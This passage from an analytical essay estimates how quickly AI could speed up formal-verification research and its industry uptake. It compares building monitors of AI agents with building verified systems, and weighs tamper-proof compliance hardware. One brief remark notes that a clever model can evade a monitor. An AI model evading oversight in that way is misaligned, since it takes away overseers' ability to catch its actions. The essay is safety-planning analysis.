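| 10 times | 3 times | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 times | 10 times | 1.7 | 0.8 |

Once research is ten times faster, speeding it up further saves less than a year. For work already past its research phase, only faster uptake by industry saves time.

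Turning the formula round gives the uptake speed that a deadline demands.

| Time available | Uptake speed-up needed for a new idea (research 10 times as fast) | Uptake speed-up needed if the research is finished |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.9 times | 1.5 times |
| 2 years | 7 times | 3.8 times |
| 1 year | 150 times | 7.5 times |

If advanced AI is five years away, modest improvements are enough. If it is one year away, a new idea has practically no chance of reaching routine use in time, and a finished tool would have to be adopted 7.5 times as fast as usual, which is about the speed of a few unusually fast transfers in the past.

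Seventeen years is also an optimistic starting point. With the same tenfold and threefold gains, a method that developed like abstract interpretation would still take 4.6 years, one like model checking 5.2, one like seL4 at least 6.2, and one like type inference 7.9.

### What the model leaves out

The model treats r as the speed of a whole phase, so work that AI doesn't speed up limits r severely. For research to go ten times as fast, such work can take up at most a tenth of the original time, even if everything else becomes instant. In the example, waiting, meetings, trials on real products and changes of mind could take at most 11 months of the original nine and a half years. The discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa of METR applies the same logic to programming. If half the work isn't writing code and can't be replaced by code, faster coding can at most double the output.

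Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how large the difference can be between faster researchers and faster progress:

1. AI progress comes from better methods and from more computing power for training. Suppose each contributes half. If computing power grows at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. Cotra allows for anything from two to three times.
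2. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If experiments and researchers matter equally, and only the researchers get faster, the researchers' speed-up has to be the square of the gain in methods. That makes it 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, which raises the figure to perhaps 10 times.

On this estimate, researchers who work ten times as fast only double the pace of progress. By the square rule in the second step, researchers would have to work a hundred times as fast to make the research phase ten times faster. That is probably too pessimistic for proofs, which need a checker rather than large experiments, but about right for hardware that engineers must build and attack.

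The formula also assumes constant speeds. If AI doubled the speed of both phases every year, starting from today's normal speed, 17 years of work would take about 3.7 years. But the better AI that writes the proofs also creates the danger, so the same acceleration would bring the deadline forward. A funder therefore can't assume both the fastest plausible research and the latest plausible deadline.

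Some delays, such as waiting for a revised certification standard or a new generation of chips, hardly depend on AI. They add a fixed number of years, which belongs in the formula as a third term. The phases can also overlap, as they did when the Astrée team refined its analyser on Airbus's own programs, so the true wait can be shorter than the sum. Much research also fails, and the formula gives a date only for research that succeeds.

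### Does history rule the payoffs out?

Rodney Brooks estimates that software takes 20 years or more to spread widely, which leads to the most pessimistic answer. The four main histories fit his estimate. The formula also supports it, because even if the research took no time, uptake would take 7.5 years, so a new idea would not be in routine use before 2034.

The best reason to think some payoffs could arrive in time is that few of them start from a new idea. The quickest projects, such as HACL* in Firefox, built on decades of earlier work. The long delays of the past are therefore strong evidence against the early arrival of payoffs that still lack their basic science, such as proofs about large language models, but much weaker evidence against new proofs made with existing tools. People remember HACL* because it succeeded, though, so we shouldn't expect every project that uses existing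 tools to move as quickly.

### Can AI shorten both phases?

Martin Kleppmann's prediction that verification will become mainstream implies that both research and uptake will speed up. When ARIA cancelled part of its programme, David Dalrymple similarly expected research to speed up. The AI-written proofs of 2026 are strong evidence that the research phase will get faster.

The main objection to expecting a threefold gain in uptake is that models excel where a computer can check the answer, whereas much of uptake depends on judgement. Somebody has to decide what a product should guarantee, whether a specification captures it, and whether the benefit justifies disturbing a working system. METR's findings support this objection, since its staff found none of the models' evaluation designs useful, and designing an evaluation also requires judgement about what is worth testing. Proofs that need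 no new specification avoid much of this difficulty, so a threefold gain is plausible for them but optimistic for most other work.

Timing weakens the argument too. AI that can shorten both phases may be the AI that the payoff is supposed to guard against. If Lifland and colleagues are right, AI could take over AI research in 2027. A payoff that had to wait for such AI and then took another three and a half years would arrive in 2030 or 2031. Payoffs that today's AI can speed up don't have this problem, which is a good reason to start work on them now.

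### What if only a few companies have to adopt?

Part of the appeal of ARIA's original plan was the idea that dangerous AI might stay with a few organizations. If only a handful of companies need a gatekeeper or a verified container for AI agents, lags measured across an industry are the wrong guide. Airbus, for example, started using Astrée only about a year after the A340 proof. If uptake takes one year instead of 7.5 and research is ten times as fast, the formula gives a wait of about two years, with no further speed-up in uptake.

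The best objection is that dangerous AI may not stay with those companies, which is the concern that led ARIA to change its plans. The argument also applies only to some harms. Verified software inside an AI company could stop a thief from copying a model, but it wouldn't protect a hospital if a criminal used a different model to attack the hospital's file parser. The hospital's own supplier would have to adopt the verified parser.

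A company that can decide quickly may still decide against using formal methods, as AT&T's engineers did with Kurshan's model checker. AI companies have another reason to hesitate, because their systems change fast. Lee cites Anthropic's figure that Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Proofs about such fast-changing software would need constant repair. AI can probably do most of the repairs, but managers racing competitors may not want to wait for them before each release.

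The argument is strongest for a small component that every AI company runs and rarely changes, such as the lowest layer of the software that isolates an agent from the rest of a machine.

### Insurance for longer timelines

Anyone who shares the expert panel's expectations can treat research with slow payoffs as insurance. A payoff that takes seventeen years would arrive in late 2043, still before 2050, without any speedup from AI. Even a one-in-four chance of a long wait for advanced AI may justify some spending on results that would be valuable then.

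If governments and companies agreed to slow AI development, research that looks too slow today would also have time to finish. Lifland and colleagues want an industry pause followed by an international agreement, but they set their dates assuming that neither happens.

But long timelines also make it less urgent to begin. Suppose a proof project costs £1 million today and will cost a tenth of that in two years because AI provers improve. A funder with ten years to spare should wait and spend the money on something else first. Insurance is therefore a poor reason to write ordinary proofs early, but a stronger reason to pay for things that better AI won't make quick, such as experience with new hardware, revised standards, and people who know both an industry and its specifications well enough to approve what an AI has proved.

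### The cost of diverting researchers

If advanced AI comes soon, the biggest drawback of this research may be that it takes people away from other safety work. The same people could build monitors that watch AI agents for suspicious actions, test new models for dangerous behaviour, or use ordinary security measures to protect models from theft. Some of that work is useful within months.

A hypothetical team could build either a monitor in six months or a verified system in three and a half years, and is certain to succeed at either. Each project helps only if it is finished before the harm it guards against occurs, so the comparison depends on when that harm is expected.

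| | Chance the monitor is in time | Chance the verified system is in time | How much more valuable the verified system must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short timelines | 90% | 30% | 3 times |
| Long timelines | 98% | 90% | 1.1 times |

The last column is the first chance divided by the second. On short timelines, the verified system has to be worth three times as much as the monitor to break even, and more if it might fail. A proof could well be worth three times as much as a monitor that a clever model can evade. It is unlikely to be worth thirty times as much, as it would need to be if its chance of arriving in time were 3% instead of 30%.

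The argument depends on researchers being able to switch. A specialist in proof assistants may have little to contribute to experiments on language models, although a funder can move money between the two more easily. Verification also takes less human work than it used to, so a project no longer has to occupy a team for years. Quick work can also lose its value quickly, since developers may have to rebuild a monitor for each new generation of models. A proof about a program remains valid as long as the program doesn't change and the proof's assumptions hold.

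The opportunity cost is therefore highest when people or money that could be used elsewhere go into years of basic research, and lowest when a specialist spends a few months directing AI provers. Many proposals for provable AI safety include both kinds of work, so a funder can support the short projects without committing to the long ones.

### Verified libraries and tamper-proof hardware

Proofs about widely used software libraries are close to routine use. The tools exist, and AI systems have applied them to real code, so only the uptake phase remains. If uptake happens three times as fast as it has historically, it would take 2.5 years instead of 7.5, which puts routine use around the middle of 2029. That is too late for the 2027 forecasts but well within a five-year deadline.

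This payoff doesn't depend on routine use, though. Each library protects its users as soon as its maintainers release the patched version, even if no one verifies another library. Attackers can already use AI to find bugs, so it is too late to get ahead of them, but a release in the next few months would still prevent later attacks.

Most of the remaining work is slow human work. Maintainers have to review patches, somebody has to approve specifications, and the proofs have to cover the processors people use. AI companies are paying for much of the proof writing, so extra safety money would probably do the most good by helping maintainers of neglected libraries review and release the results. The opportunity cost is low because the projects are short and find real bugs along the way.

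Hardware that checks compliance with an international agreement on AI is much further off. Nobody knows how to build a device that could withstand tampering by the government that owns the data centre, so nearly all of the research phase is still to come.

AI can help design such a device and prove its logic correct, but engineers must still manufacture it, attack it with heat, cutting tools and power faults, and manufacture it again. Even with research ten times as fast and uptake three times as fast, the formula gives 3.5 years. If one round of chip design and production adds a fixed two years, the device would be ready in the spring of 2032. With research only three times as fast, which seems more realistic for physical experiments, it would be ready in mid-2034.

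Uptake could be faster than in the historical cases because few buildings would need the hardware and governments could require it. But governments would first have to agree on the limits and trust a device that another country might have helped to make. Faster proof writing does little to help with either.

If the forecasts of advanced AI by 2027 are right, this payoff will arrive several years too late. If the expert panel's median date is right, it will arrive with time to spare, even if the work takes three times as long as the optimistic estimate. A pause would also allow more time, but the new hardware would not be ready for the checks needed when the pause began. Inspectors would have to start with existing security chips and records of who bought which processors, then switch to stronger hardware later. Since companies have little reason to develop the stronger hardware themselves,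 public or philanthropic money would make more difference here than it does for software libraries. It is a sensible investment only for a funder who sees a real chance of long timelines or an agreed slowdown.
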